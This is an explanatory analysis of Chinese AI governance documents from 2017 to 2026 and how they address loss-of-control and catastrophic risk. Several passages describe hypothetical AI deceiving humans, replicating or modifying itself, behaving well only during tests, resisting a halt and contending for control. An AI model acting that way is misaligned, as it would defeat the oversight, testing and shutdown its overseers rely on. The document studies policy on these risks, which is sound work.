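# Frontier and loss-of-control risk in Chinese state AI governance documents

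## Who issues China's AI governance documents and what force they carry

Frontier AI risk is the danger that the most capable AI systems cause very large-scale harm. It covers loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside effective human direction, and misuse, in which people use a system for purposes such as building weapons of mass destruction. Chinese state bodies have written about keeping AI controllable since 2017. Since 2024, they and associated institutes and industry groups have described both dangers in increasing detail.

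China's AI governance documents differ widely in force, and news reports often blur the difference. An editor's note in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) names "the Chinese government" as the issuer of the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 of September 2026. The official notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names TC260, a standards committee that wrote the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet, data and AI. Compliance with the framework is voluntary.

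### The ladder of authority

The *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2023) distinguishes laws, administrative regulations of the State Council (the cabinet), local regulations, and rules, the form ministries use. A second statute ranks technical standards. The other texts in the table are policy, advice or promises.

| Kind of text | Issuer | Who has to obey | AI example |
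|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Everyone | Cybersecurity Law, with an AI article added in October 2025 |
| Plan or opinion | State Council, sometimes with the Party leadership | Lower levels of government | National Emergency Response Plan, revised February 2025 |
| Ministry rule | CAC and ministries | The companies it covers | Rules on generative AI services, 2023 |
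| Mandatory national standard (GB) | Standardization Administration of China | Anyone offering the product or service | GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI-generated content |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | Standardization Administration of China | Nobody, taken alone | GB/T 45654-2025, on the safety of generative AI services |
| Technical committee document | TC260 | Nobody | AI Safety Governance Frameworks 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 |
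| Diplomatic initiative | Foreign ministry | Nobody | Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 |
| Institute report | Research institutes such as CAICT | Nobody | CAICT's AI safety report, November 2025 |
| Industry pledge | Industry bodies such as AIIA | Signatories, on their word | AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 |

China's national laws, the highest-ranking of these documents, contain little on AI. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, judged in *AI Safety in China #23* that the new article on AI in the Cybersecurity Law is mainly a policy signal and puts no new duties on developers. The government announced plans for a general AI law in June 2023, according to Kwan Yee Ng's talk *AI Policy in China*. By March 2025, the Standing Committee was promising only to "strengthen legislative research", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*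 (2025). Groups of legal scholars have published draft laws, but these have no official standing. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, it was still unclear in spring 2026 whether or when a law would be passed.

Plans and opinions assign tasks to officials. The revised emergency plan, for example, lists AI safety among the risks to monitor, along with animal epidemics and financial anomalies. Such a plan does not bind companies, though it may affect them once ministries act on it. Party documents are outside the legal hierarchy but guide everything in it. The most important one for AI is the resolution of the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Party's Central Committee in July 2024, which called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety. Ng counts plenum resolutions among the most authoritative signs of what the leadership thinks.

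Most duties specific to AI companies come from ministry rules. The CAC has led three sets of rules, covering recommendation algorithms, "deep synthesis" (deepfakes) and generative AI services. Developers have to enter their services in an algorithm registry and carry out a safety self-assessment as part of the filing. Regulators have so far been concerned with social stability and data security. Ng points out that they could use the same filing for other purposes, such as asking developers to test whether a model helps with biological weapons.

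Article 2 of the National People's Congress's *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires companies to follow mandatory standards, while the state only "encourages" the use of recommended ones. China Justice Observer's *Standardization Law* summarises the statute as prohibiting anyone from making, selling, importing or providing a product or service that falls short of a mandatory standard.

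In practice, the distinction between binding and voluntary documents is less sharp. When Ng spoke in 2024, the compulsory self-assessment largely followed a voluntary technical document that TC260 had published that February. Because the filing was compulsory, a developer who wanted to pass had good reason to treat the document as binding. It can also be hard to find out what a standard requires. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET) complained in *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) that the standards body often holds back full texts for months. As of December 2025, CSET had found no public full text of two generative AI standards finalised that April.

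The lower-ranking documents are not binding, and they are evidence of different things. The CAC called Framework 2.0 a "technical document" of TC260 when announcing it (translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*). Such documents may later become national standards, so they give some idea of where regulation could go. In a diplomatic initiative, China tells foreign governments what it would like from them. An initiative can also shape domestic work, and TC260 presents its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) as a way to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative. A report from an institute shows what a ministry's advisers think, which the ministry may or may not act on. There is no penalty for breaking the December 2024 pledge, which 17 companies endorsed, although CAICT did ask the signatories for details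 of how they were carrying it out.

### The issuing bodies

In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, call the CAC the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. It leads work on the binding rules and guides the non-binding Frameworks. TC260, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, is formally a committee of the Standardization Administration of China, but Sheehan and Singer place it under the CAC. The acknowledgements in TC260's Framework 2.0 include government-linked technical institutes, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei.

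CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, is also under the CAC. It watches for attacks and publishes warnings, such as one in March 2026 about OpenClaw, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with tools) that had spread quickly in China. CNCERT also organised the drafting of Framework 2.0, while TC260 itself organised the drafting of Framework 3.0. Xinhua names only two of the bodies that took part in drafting 3.0, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre, so it is unclear whether CNCERT also took part.

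The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology signs some rules jointly with the CAC, and in December 2024 it set up its own AI standards committee, which writes standards for industry. The ministry's think tank is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes CAICT as central to standard-setting, safety evaluations and corporate commitments. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which works closely with CAICT, launched the 2024 pledge.

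The Ministry of Science and Technology has worked mostly through research ethics, and the foreign ministry handles texts meant for other governments. Neither has a role in AI rules comparable to the CAC's.

The two tracks share people. In March 2026 TC260 created a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab. Its vice-chairs come from CNCERT and CAICT, as well as from a research institute of the police ministry and a state centre that evaluates information security. So when the same danger appears in a CAICT report and a TC260 Framework, the two may not be independent opinions.

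### From advisory text to binding rule

Chinese regulators often let a technical document circulate before they write a binding requirement. The usual example is the labelling of AI-generated content, where the formal process moved quickly.

On 9 September 2024, TC260 released Framework 1.0, which lists risks, from biased data to AI that escapes human control, and countermeasures for each. In January 2025 the committee asked for comments on a draft AI Safety Standards System, a plan for the standards needed to put the Framework into practice. Concordia AI counted 24 current and future standards in the draft. An annex matches them to the Framework's risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Calls for Comments on the Draft AI Security Standards System* (2025), a notice from the European standards bodies' expert office in China.

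On 14 March 2025 the CAC, the industry ministry, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator issued the Labelling Measures. The mandatory standard GB 45438-2025, released alongside them, specifies how to label. Both took effect on 1 September 2025, as Loeb & Loeb's *China’s AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) explains. Labelling became an enforceable duty just under a year after the Framework came out. Providers must now add visible labels and labels in a file's metadata. Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reported that DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, Douyin and other companies introduced watermarks, disclaimers and detection tools.

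Sheehan and Singer cite the labelling standards as a sign that China is likely to turn guidance into binding tools much faster than the United States does. They may well be right about the speed, but the dates do not suggest that the Framework led to the labelling duty. The CAC published its draft of the Measures in September 2024, the same month as the Framework, and the final requirements resemble those in an older TC260 practice guide, as *China released new measures for labelling AI-generated and synthetic content* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes. *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (Inside Privacy, 2025) traces the duty to label back further, to existing rules on algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI. TC260 was also already developing one mandatory AI standard when the draft Standards System appeared. It seems that the CAC had decided what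 it wanted, TC260 worked out the technical detail, and the Framework and the draft System organised the programme.

Content can also drop out when a document becomes a standard. TC260's February 2024 technical document on generative AI advised providers to watch for long-term dangers, including deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons. The committee then began turning the document into a national standard. Ng observed that the first draft, in May 2024, did not mention those dangers. The final version of April 2025 kept the draft's focus on current harms, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*. The draft Standards System proposes a guide to safety guardrails that would address loss of control, but Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was writing it. A frontier risk that appears in a Framework is therefore a candidate for regulation but may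 go no further.

### Terms that recur in the texts

"Loss of control" (*shikong*, 失控) has several meanings in Chinese. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has a principle on "preventing loss of control" and gives the behaviour of AI agents as an example. A few pages later, in a passage about robot fleets and automated warehouses, it uses the same word for a single machine that malfunctions and sets off a chain of accidents. The committee uses a different phrase, "escape from human control" (脱离人类控制), for people losing control of AI as a whole. Framework 2.0 also uses "loss of control" for losing control over knowledge of weapons. The number of times the word appears in a document is therefore a poor measure of how worried its drafters are about runaway AI.

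Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm so large that societies could not easily recover from it, whatever the cause. TC260's Framework 3.0 calls for research towards agreed guidelines on AI's "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险), but that passage sets no threshold for what counts as one. CBRN misuse means using AI to develop or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The usual Chinese list covers nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and adds missiles.

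Classification (*fenlei*, 分类) sorts risks by kind. Since Framework 2.0, the main classes have been inherent risks, which are flaws in the technology; application risks, which arise from its use; and derivative risks, which are wider effects on society, including escape from human control. The English half of Framework 3.0 calls this last class "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another. Grading (*fenji*, 分级) ranks risks by severity, so that worse risks get stricter measures. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, Framework 2.0 has five grades, from low to extremely serious, based on where a system operates, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it.

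The word *anquan* (安全) is hard to translate into English because it means both "safety" and "security". SESEC called TC260's framework the "AI Security Governance Framework" in early 2025, but called the new version the "AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0" that September. Jeffrey Ding kept both words when he translated CAICT's 2025 report for ChinAI as the *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*. The choice matters because English readers tend to associate "AI safety" with runaway systems and "AI security" with hackers, while *anquan* covers both, as well as political censorship. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that foreign observers who see the phrase "AI safety" in a Chinese pledge may imagine more agreement than exists. For example, CSET translates the title of the recommended standard on generative AI as "Basic Safety Requirements", but in its translation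 of the 2024 draft, CSET describes the standard's main purpose as stopping AI systems from producing content that the Communist Party finds objectionable.

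## From controllable technology to the Global AI Governance Initiative, 2017 to 2023

In July 2017 the State Council published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Almost all of the plan concerns research, industry and talent, but near the start it lists some problems AI might cause, such as upheaval in employment, violations of privacy and strain on international norms. It concludes that China must "ensure the safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI" (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). Chinese officials have called for "controllable" (可控) AI ever since, but over the next six years they changed their minds several times about what should be controlled and who should be responsible for controlling it.

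### From controllable development to controllable systems

The 2017 plan's requirement of controllability applies mostly to the development of AI as a whole. A later passage repeats the aim and gives priority to AI's effect on jobs in the near term and on social ethics in the long term. The notice at the head of the Chinese original, 国务院's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), addresses the plan to provincial governments, ministries and the State Council's own agencies. These bodies were to build an early-warning mechanism for AI security, devise tests for AI products, and supervise both the design of algorithms and their use. By 2025 China was to have "AI security assessment and control capabilities". The plan encouraged companies to regulate themselves and promised tougher discipline for those that abused data or violated privacy.

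The plan's drafters wanted China to work with other countries on "major international common problems such as robot alienation and safety supervision". They did not explain "robot alienation". In Marxist vocabulary, alienation is what happens when something people have made comes to dominate them, so the phrase may refer to machines escaping their makers' control. It appears only in passing, in a paragraph on law and ethics. Heide notes in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, that the plan and later documents rarely mention general AI, the kind of system that most fears of losing control of AI are about.

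The office in charge of the plan then set up a national committee of experts on AI governance (国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会). In June 2019 the committee published eight principles for responsible AI, *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019). Under the fifth, "safe and controllable" (安全可控), AI systems should keep improving in "transparency, explainability, reliability and controllability" until people can audit, supervise, trace and trust them. Systems should also be robust and resist interference. Controllability was now a property of a system that engineers could improve by degrees, like reliability. The principles applied to everyone involved in developing AI but carried no penalties.

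The last principle, on "agile governance", calls for continuing research into the potential risks of "more advanced AI" in the future (未来更高级人工智能), so that AI always develops in a direction that benefits humanity. The committee did not describe these risks or say who should study them.

### The right to halt a system

The phrase "always under human control" comes from a longer text, 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), known in English as the Ethical Norms for New Generation AI. The same committee issued it on 25 September 2021, fourteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Article 3 gives people the right to decide whether to accept an AI service, to leave an interaction with AI at any time, and to halt an AI system at any time, "ensuring that AI is always under human control" (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下). The verb for halting, 中止, usually means to suspend rather than to end permanently.

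The Norms apply to individuals, companies and institutions that manage, develop, supply or use AI, and each group has its own articles:

- Officials who manage AI should monitor risks and set up effective early warning.
- Developers should make their systems more controllable, and gradually make them verifiable and predictable too, two qualities that the 2019 principles did not mention.
- Suppliers should give users a simple way to switch out of AI mode, prepare for emergencies, and stand ready to help "relevant parties" intervene in a system.
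- Users should learn the skills to operate AI and handle emergencies, and should report security flaws they find.

Like the 2019 principles, the Norms set no penalty for violations. The committee kept the power to interpret them, and it invited ministries, companies and universities to write more specific rules of their own.

In November 2022 the foreign ministry presented the idea to other governments. Xinhua (2022) reported that on 16 November China submitted a paper on AI ethics to a meeting in Geneva of the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty under which governments also discuss autonomous weapons. The ministry had published a position paper on regulating military uses of AI a year earlier, but the new one covered AI in general. In its key sentence, the Chinese government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance*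 (2022) says that governments "should require R&D entities" to regulate themselves, to avoid the premature use of technologies that may have serious consequences, and to "ensure that AI is always under the control of humans".

In the 2022 paper, human control became a requirement that governments should impose on developers. The 2021 Norms had paired human control with a person's right to switch the system off, which the 2022 paper does not mention. The paper tells governments to "bear in mind worst-case scenarios" but does not say what those would be.

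### What "control" meant before ChatGPT

These texts are too short to settle whether they were written out of fear of autonomous machines or simply a wish for well-built ones, but most of the evidence favours the second reading. Both the 2019 principles and the 2021 Norms list "controllability" with transparency and reliability, which any engineer would want in a safety-critical system. The right to halt a system comes after the rights to refuse a service and to leave an interaction, and reads like consumer protection. The next item in the Norms makes humans ultimately responsible for AI, which suggests that another reason for keeping them in control was to ensure that someone could be held accountable for what the machine does.

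None of the texts addresses a system that keeps running after someone tries to stop it, although a right to halt a system is only useful if the system reliably stops. One would expect the drafters to have covered this case if they had been thinking of a system that escapes its operators.

Still, at least one committee member took the more alarming possibility seriously. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that there was a risk of AI "causing the extinction of humankind", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from a US nonprofit that works on the dangers of superhuman AI. But Zeng's *China responsible on AI ethical governance* (2022) explained the foreign ministry's paper in much milder terms, as an ordinary ethical standard. It said that AI should remain under "meaningful human control"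 and described the paper's values as consistent with UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics. In the debate over autonomous weapons, "meaningful human control" usually means that a person, not the machine, decides on the use of force.

### Domestic policy and the Security Council speech in 2023

In late April 2023, after ChatGPT's release, the Politburo called for attention to developing "general artificial intelligence", building an environment for innovation, and "risk prevention", according to the readout of its meeting. Heide describes this as the first time a Politburo readout had promoted general AI. The South China Morning Post reported in *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* that China's leaders had publicly expressed concerns about artificial general intelligence.

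That reads a lot into very little text. The part on risk is six characters long (重视防范风险) and does not specify any risk. The term that the newspaper took to mean artificial general intelligence, 通用人工智能, can also mean general-purpose AI, which would include chatbots that already existed. Heide notes that the state-run Economic Daily defined it as AI with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", which does not settle which meaning was intended either. The readout does show that the Politburo wanted this technology developed and expected it to carry some risk.

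The Beijing city government followed within weeks with plans to support large models, mostly by securing more computing power and data. The plans included a call for research on "intent alignment", or getting AI systems to do what people intend. Heide points out that such research is a central part of safety work at some leading AI companies. City officials also wanted independent non-profit bodies to develop ways of evaluating models.

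National regulators focused mainly on content and data. On 10 July 2023 the CAC and six other agencies adopted the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August. Like the CAC's earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis, the Measures put enforceable duties on companies. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and keep out material that incites subversion or separatism. They must also prevent discrimination, use lawfully sourced training data, protect personal information and label generated images and video. If they find illegal content, they must stop it, correct the model and report it to the authorities. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also file with the authorities and carry out a self-assessment. Regulators can order a company to suspend a service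 if it refuses to correct violations or if the case is serious.

The Measures contain nothing on human control, dangerous capabilities or weapons. The closest provision is Article 14, which requires providers to act against users who engage in "illegal activities" and to report them. This would presumably cover someone using a chatbot to build a weapon, but providers have no duty to check beforehand whether the model could help. The Measures also do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a company could train a very capable model and use it internally without being covered. This exemption is sensible in rules about what the public reads, but it would be strange in rules about catastrophic risk, because a dangerous model can do harm before it is released.

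Eight days later, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, used much stronger language at the Security Council meeting where Zeng also spoke. According to the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), Zhang warned that AI's effects "may exceed human cognitive boundaries" and asked countries to prevent the technology "from running away from us like a wild horse". He also wanted them to ensure "that risks beyond human control do not occur" and that people could press a "pause button" at critical moments. The Chinese mission's English version, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, uses "stop button" instead.

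Zhang also asked leading technology companies to avoid developing or using risky technologies that may have serious negative consequences. This comes closer to the idea of losing control of AI than any of the earlier Chinese texts. But most of the specific harms in the speech were familiar: false information, lost privacy, inequality, unemployment and misuse by terrorists. The speech was addressed to diplomats and placed no duty on any Chinese company.

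### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a forum in Beijing for countries in the Belt and Road programme of overseas investment. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the text in English as *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) and in Chinese as *全球人工智能治理倡议*. It opens by warning of "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges", then makes eleven proposals. Five of its points concern catastrophic risk or how countries could cooperate against it.

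The Global AI Governance Initiative says developers should make AI more explainable and predictable and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". In Chinese, the quoted phrase is identical to the one in the 2021 Norms, and the words that follow it, on AI that people can review, monitor, trace and trust, exactly match the 2019 principles. The ministry thus took its best-known sentence on AI risk from two older ethics texts, neither of which described an AI system escaping control. Like the ministry's 2022 paper, the Initiative places the duty on developers and leaves out the individual's right to halt a system.

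The phrase was still in use in July 2026, when Xi said in a speech that AI must be "always under human control" and called for measures "to forestall loss of control", as MIRI records. The word for loss of control, 失控, does not appear in the Initiative, the 2021 Norms or the 2019 principles.

The Global AI Governance Initiative proposes that countries work together against the misuse of AI by "terrorists, extreme forces, and transnational organized criminal groups". The proposal doesn't specify what these groups might do, so it covers both a terrorist group using AI to make a pathogen and a criminal gang using it to run an online scam. Misuse by governments comes under a separate proposal on sovereignty, which opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' affairs.

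The English text of the Global AI Governance Initiative calls for "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" and "tiered and category-based management". The Chinese phrase for the testing system, 风险等级测试评估体系 (literally "risk level testing assessment system"), leaves the order of steps open. Officials might test a system to determine its risk level, or they might assign the level first and use it to decide which tests the system needs. The Initiative defines no levels, gives no criteria for setting them and names no tester. Chinese bodies did not try to define levels until later. The foreign ministry's 2022 paper had already recommended tiered management, and the generative AI rules also mention it, so the Initiative's new element is the link to testing.

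In the Initiative, the ministry wrote that all countries, "especially major countries", should take "a prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI. It did not propose banning any weapon or reserving any decision for humans. On this point the Initiative was weaker than Zhang's statement to the Security Council three months earlier that autonomous machine killing must not occur.

The ministry opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and also opposed using "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the AI supply chain. The Chinese version describes both the obstruction and the disruption as "malicious" (恶意), a word the English version omits. The proposal names no country, but US-led export controls were making it harder for Chinese developers to obtain advanced computing power, as Heide had noted that year. In the same proposal,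 the ministry said that every country has an equal right to develop AI and called for making AI technology publicly available as open source.

These positions limit the safety measures China could accept. If every country has an equal right to develop AI, it is hard to justify an agreement that lets a few governments decide who may train the most capable models. Open release also makes misuse harder to stop, because a developer cannot monitor or cut off people who run the model on their own machines. The Initiative calls for both openness and action against terrorists but does not discuss how to reconcile them.

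The Initiative's biggest gap is that it does not define "human control". It does not specify whether a person must approve each action, whether it is enough that someone can shut the system down, or whether the humans are users, companies or the state. It also does not cover what should happen if control fails. It sets no threshold at which a risk is serious enough to delay or stop development, and it gives countries no way to check on one another. It supports talks at the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI, but the ministry did not say what powers that institution should have.

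Some vagueness is normal in a document meant to attract broad support from other governments, and officials may have preferred to leave the details to technical bodies. *AI's ethical governance emphasized* (Jiang, 2023) reports that Chinese officials at a November 2023 event stressed the need for rules to keep AI from threatening humanity and said the Initiative offered constructive solutions. China has continued to use the text abroad, submitting it to a United Nations panel on science and technology in November 2025 as *Contribution by China* (2025).

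### The Bletchley Declaration

Two weeks after Xi's announcement, China attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. On the first day, the UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries, including China, and the European Union had agreed to a declaration. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) is much more specific about frontier risk than anything China had issued itself. It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. It names biotechnology and cybersecurity as areas of special concern and describes "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It also says that developers of the most powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing.

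None of the Chinese texts discussed here from 2017 to October 2023 describes AI risk as catastrophic or connects AI to biological dangers. By agreeing to the declaration, China publicly accepted that such risks exist. It is less clear how far this reflected official thinking in Beijing, because the summit's hosts set the agenda and the declaration is a political statement with no penalties. The declaration also accommodates countries that disagree about regulation by letting each government classify risks according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

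China's ambassador in London, Zheng Zeguang, presented the Initiative to British readers the following week in *We will work with global community on AI* (2023). He grouped its eleven proposals under development, security and governance, placing military AI and misuse by terrorists in the development group. Under security, he mentioned a system for testing and assessing risk, and AI that people can review, monitor and trace, but left out the Initiative's words about keeping AI under human control.

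## The first official accounts of AI escaping human control, 2024

By the end of 2023, Chinese officials had repeatedly called for AI to stay under human control, but their documents did not describe how people might lose that control. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, began to do so in 2024. In February it told companies to be careful with AI that can deceive people or copy itself, and in September it published a one-sentence scenario in which AI tries to take control from humans. In July, a diplomatic declaration and a Party decision called more generally for oversight of AI safety.

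### A sentence on long-term risks

The February document, TC260's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024), is usually called by its number, TC260-003. It sets out how companies should carry out the safety assessment they submit when they file a generative AI service with regulators. Most of it concerns training data and the content models produce.

But the last sentence of chapter 4, on general provisions, requires providers to pay close attention to the long-term risks of generative AI, and to treat with caution any AI that may be able to deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself. They must also focus on the risk that people use generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

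The three abilities matter because each could defeat an ordinary safeguard. A system that copies itself to other computers can keep running after its operators shut down the original. A system that modifies itself may remove the safeguards its developers tested. A system that deceives people could hide either problem.

The sentence is formally a requirement because the Chinese text uses 应 ("shall"), while TC260 marks its recommendations with 宜 ("should"). But it is hard to check whether a company has paid attention or been cautious. TC260 provided no test for any of the three abilities and did not specify what a company should do if it finds one.

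The sentence was a late addition. It does not appear in the general provisions of the draft that TC260 published on 11 October 2023, which CSET translated. Three weeks after that draft, China agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, which warned about biotechnology, cybersecurity and control. The declaration may have influenced the addition, but a simpler explanation may be that researchers at the drafting organisations, which included the Shanghai AI Lab, Zhipu AI, Baidu and several universities, would have known the international debate anyway.

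The October draft had companies assess themselves against every provision. In the final version, TC260 limited the assessment to chapters 5 to 8, so it doesn't cover the new sentence in chapter 4. TC260 may only have wanted to exclude the scope and definitions, which contain nothing to assess. Still, a company can conclude that its service "fully meets the requirements" (全部符合要求) without checking whether its model can copy itself.

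CSET's translation of the final version, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), mostly renders *anquan* as "safety" but uses "security risks" for malware and weapons, where the danger comes from people who intend harm.

### The 31 risks that companies do have to test

An appendix to TC260-003 lists 31 risks in five groups, and TC260 recommends a minimum number of test questions for each risk.

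| Group | Risks | Examples | Test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion or separatism, promoting terrorism | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, sex or age | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, leaking trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of people's rights | 7 | Invading privacy, damaging a reputation | 20 |
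| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate medical information | 20 |

Companies must test their models on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a bank that should hold at least 2,000, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. A separate bank holds questions the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of 300 or more. To limit excessive caution, the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of acceptable questions on subjects such as Chinese history, culture and religion. Staff inspect at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 96 percent must be clean. TC260 also recommends a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, updated weekly.

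A company could fit some weapons questions into this scheme. A request for help with a pathogen might come under "endangering national security", or under the catch-all item for other content that the law prohibits. But the pass rates would make this a weak safeguard. If 50 questions in a bank of 2,000 were about weapons, a model that answered all 50 dangerously could still be expected to score 97.5 percent if its other answers were acceptable. The refusal test has the same weakness. Its bank should hold at least 500 questions, with at least 20 for each risk it covers, so a risk could make up only 4 percent of the bank. A pass rate of 90 or 95 percent may be reasonable for offensive remarks, where each failure does limited harm, but a single useful answer about a pathogen could be enough for a terrorist.

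Self-replication and self-modification are actions, so a question bank, which tests only what a system writes, is even less suited to assessing them. To find out whether a model can copy itself, a tester has to give it tools and a computer and watch what it does.

TC260 left the sentence out when it turned the document into a national standard. This may be because the overview of the May 2024 draft limits the standard to the key issues that generative AI services "currently face" (CSET's translation). The final standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and still lists 31 risks.

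### The Shanghai Declaration and the Third Plenum

The Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance came out on 4 July 2024 at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. It encourages governments to write their own AI laws and to set up testing and assessment based on risk levels, an idea taken from the Global AI Governance Initiative. It also calls for AI that people can review, monitor and trace, and for human decision-making and supervision. Its safety passage mostly covers data security, privacy, disinformation and misuse by criminals and terrorists. The declaration is not binding and does not describe AI escaping control.

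Two weeks later, the Third Plenum of the Party's Central Committee adopted a long reform decision that includes a short instruction to establish a system for overseeing AI safety (建立人工智能安全监管制度). The instruction has far more authority inside China than the declaration, but it does not define AI safety or name a regulator. It appears in a passage on public safety, alongside biosecurity and cybersecurity, so the leadership at least saw AI as a possible source of public emergencies as well as a problem of online content.

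### How Framework 1.0 is organised

TC260 released the AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 on 9 September 2024, at the main forum of China Cybersecurity Week in Guangzhou, according to Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024). The framework does not mention the Party's decision, although the plenum had taken place less than two months earlier.

The Framework starts with four principles: be inclusive and prudent, identify risks and adapt to them quickly, combine technology with management, and cooperate internationally. It then lists 26 risks, technical measures against them, and ten broader governance measures, such as research on explaining AI decisions. The last chapter gives separate advice to developers, service providers, users in key sectors such as government and infrastructure, and the general public. As China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks*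 (2024) observed, everyone from developers to ordinary internet users has a part to play.

Half of the 26 risks are inherent in the technology, such as biased training data, stolen models and systems that nobody can explain. The other half arise when people apply AI, and TC260 sorts them into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. The real-world risks include help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. AI becoming uncontrollable is classed as an ethical risk and comes last on the list, after social discrimination and changes in traditional views on employment, fertility and education.

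This is an odd place for the risk. TC260 traces risks either to technical flaws or to "misuse, abuse, and malicious use of AI". A system could seek power for itself even if everyone used it properly, so this risk would fit better among the inherent risks, next to systems whose reasoning people cannot follow. The classification has practical consequences because a table at the end of the Framework matches each risk with technical measures and each group of risks with governance measures.

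### The scenario in Chinese and English

The Framework describes the scenario in a single sentence: as AI develops quickly, it may obtain outside resources on its own, replicate itself, become self-aware, seek external power and, in TC260's official English, end up "attempting to seize control from humans". The Framework gives no date or likelihood and does not explain how one step would lead to the next.

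In *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Straits Times, 2026), Reuters described this as the first explicit future loss-of-control scenario in a Chinese AI safety framework. TC260-003 had named some of the same elements just over six months earlier, but it did not describe what they could lead to in combination.

Reuters worded the scenario differently from TC260's English version. It reported that "it could not be ruled out" that future AI would do these things, creating a risk of "competing with humans for control". This is closer to the Chinese phrases 不排除 ("not rule out") and 谋求与人类争夺控制权 ("seek to contend with humans for control"). Both Chinese phrases also appear in Framework 2.0, which revised the scenario in 2025. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, quotes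 them from Framework 2.0.

The Chinese is more cautious about whether any of this will happen. TC260 does not rule out a risk, while the English states that "there is a risk". The Chinese verb 争夺 also describes a contest that either side might win, whereas "seize" suggests that the AI simply takes control. In the Chinese sentence, the earlier steps bring about (带来) the contest for control. The English lists it as one more item, which loses the idea that people might prevent it by stopping an earlier step. Someone who read only the English would probably think TC260 was more alarmed than it was, and less interested in how the danger would develop.

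The scenario keeps self-replication from TC260-003 but leaves out deception and self-modification. It adds outside resources, self-awareness and power. Leaving out deception was a loss, because a system that behaves well only during tests could undermine most of the testing the Framework recommends.

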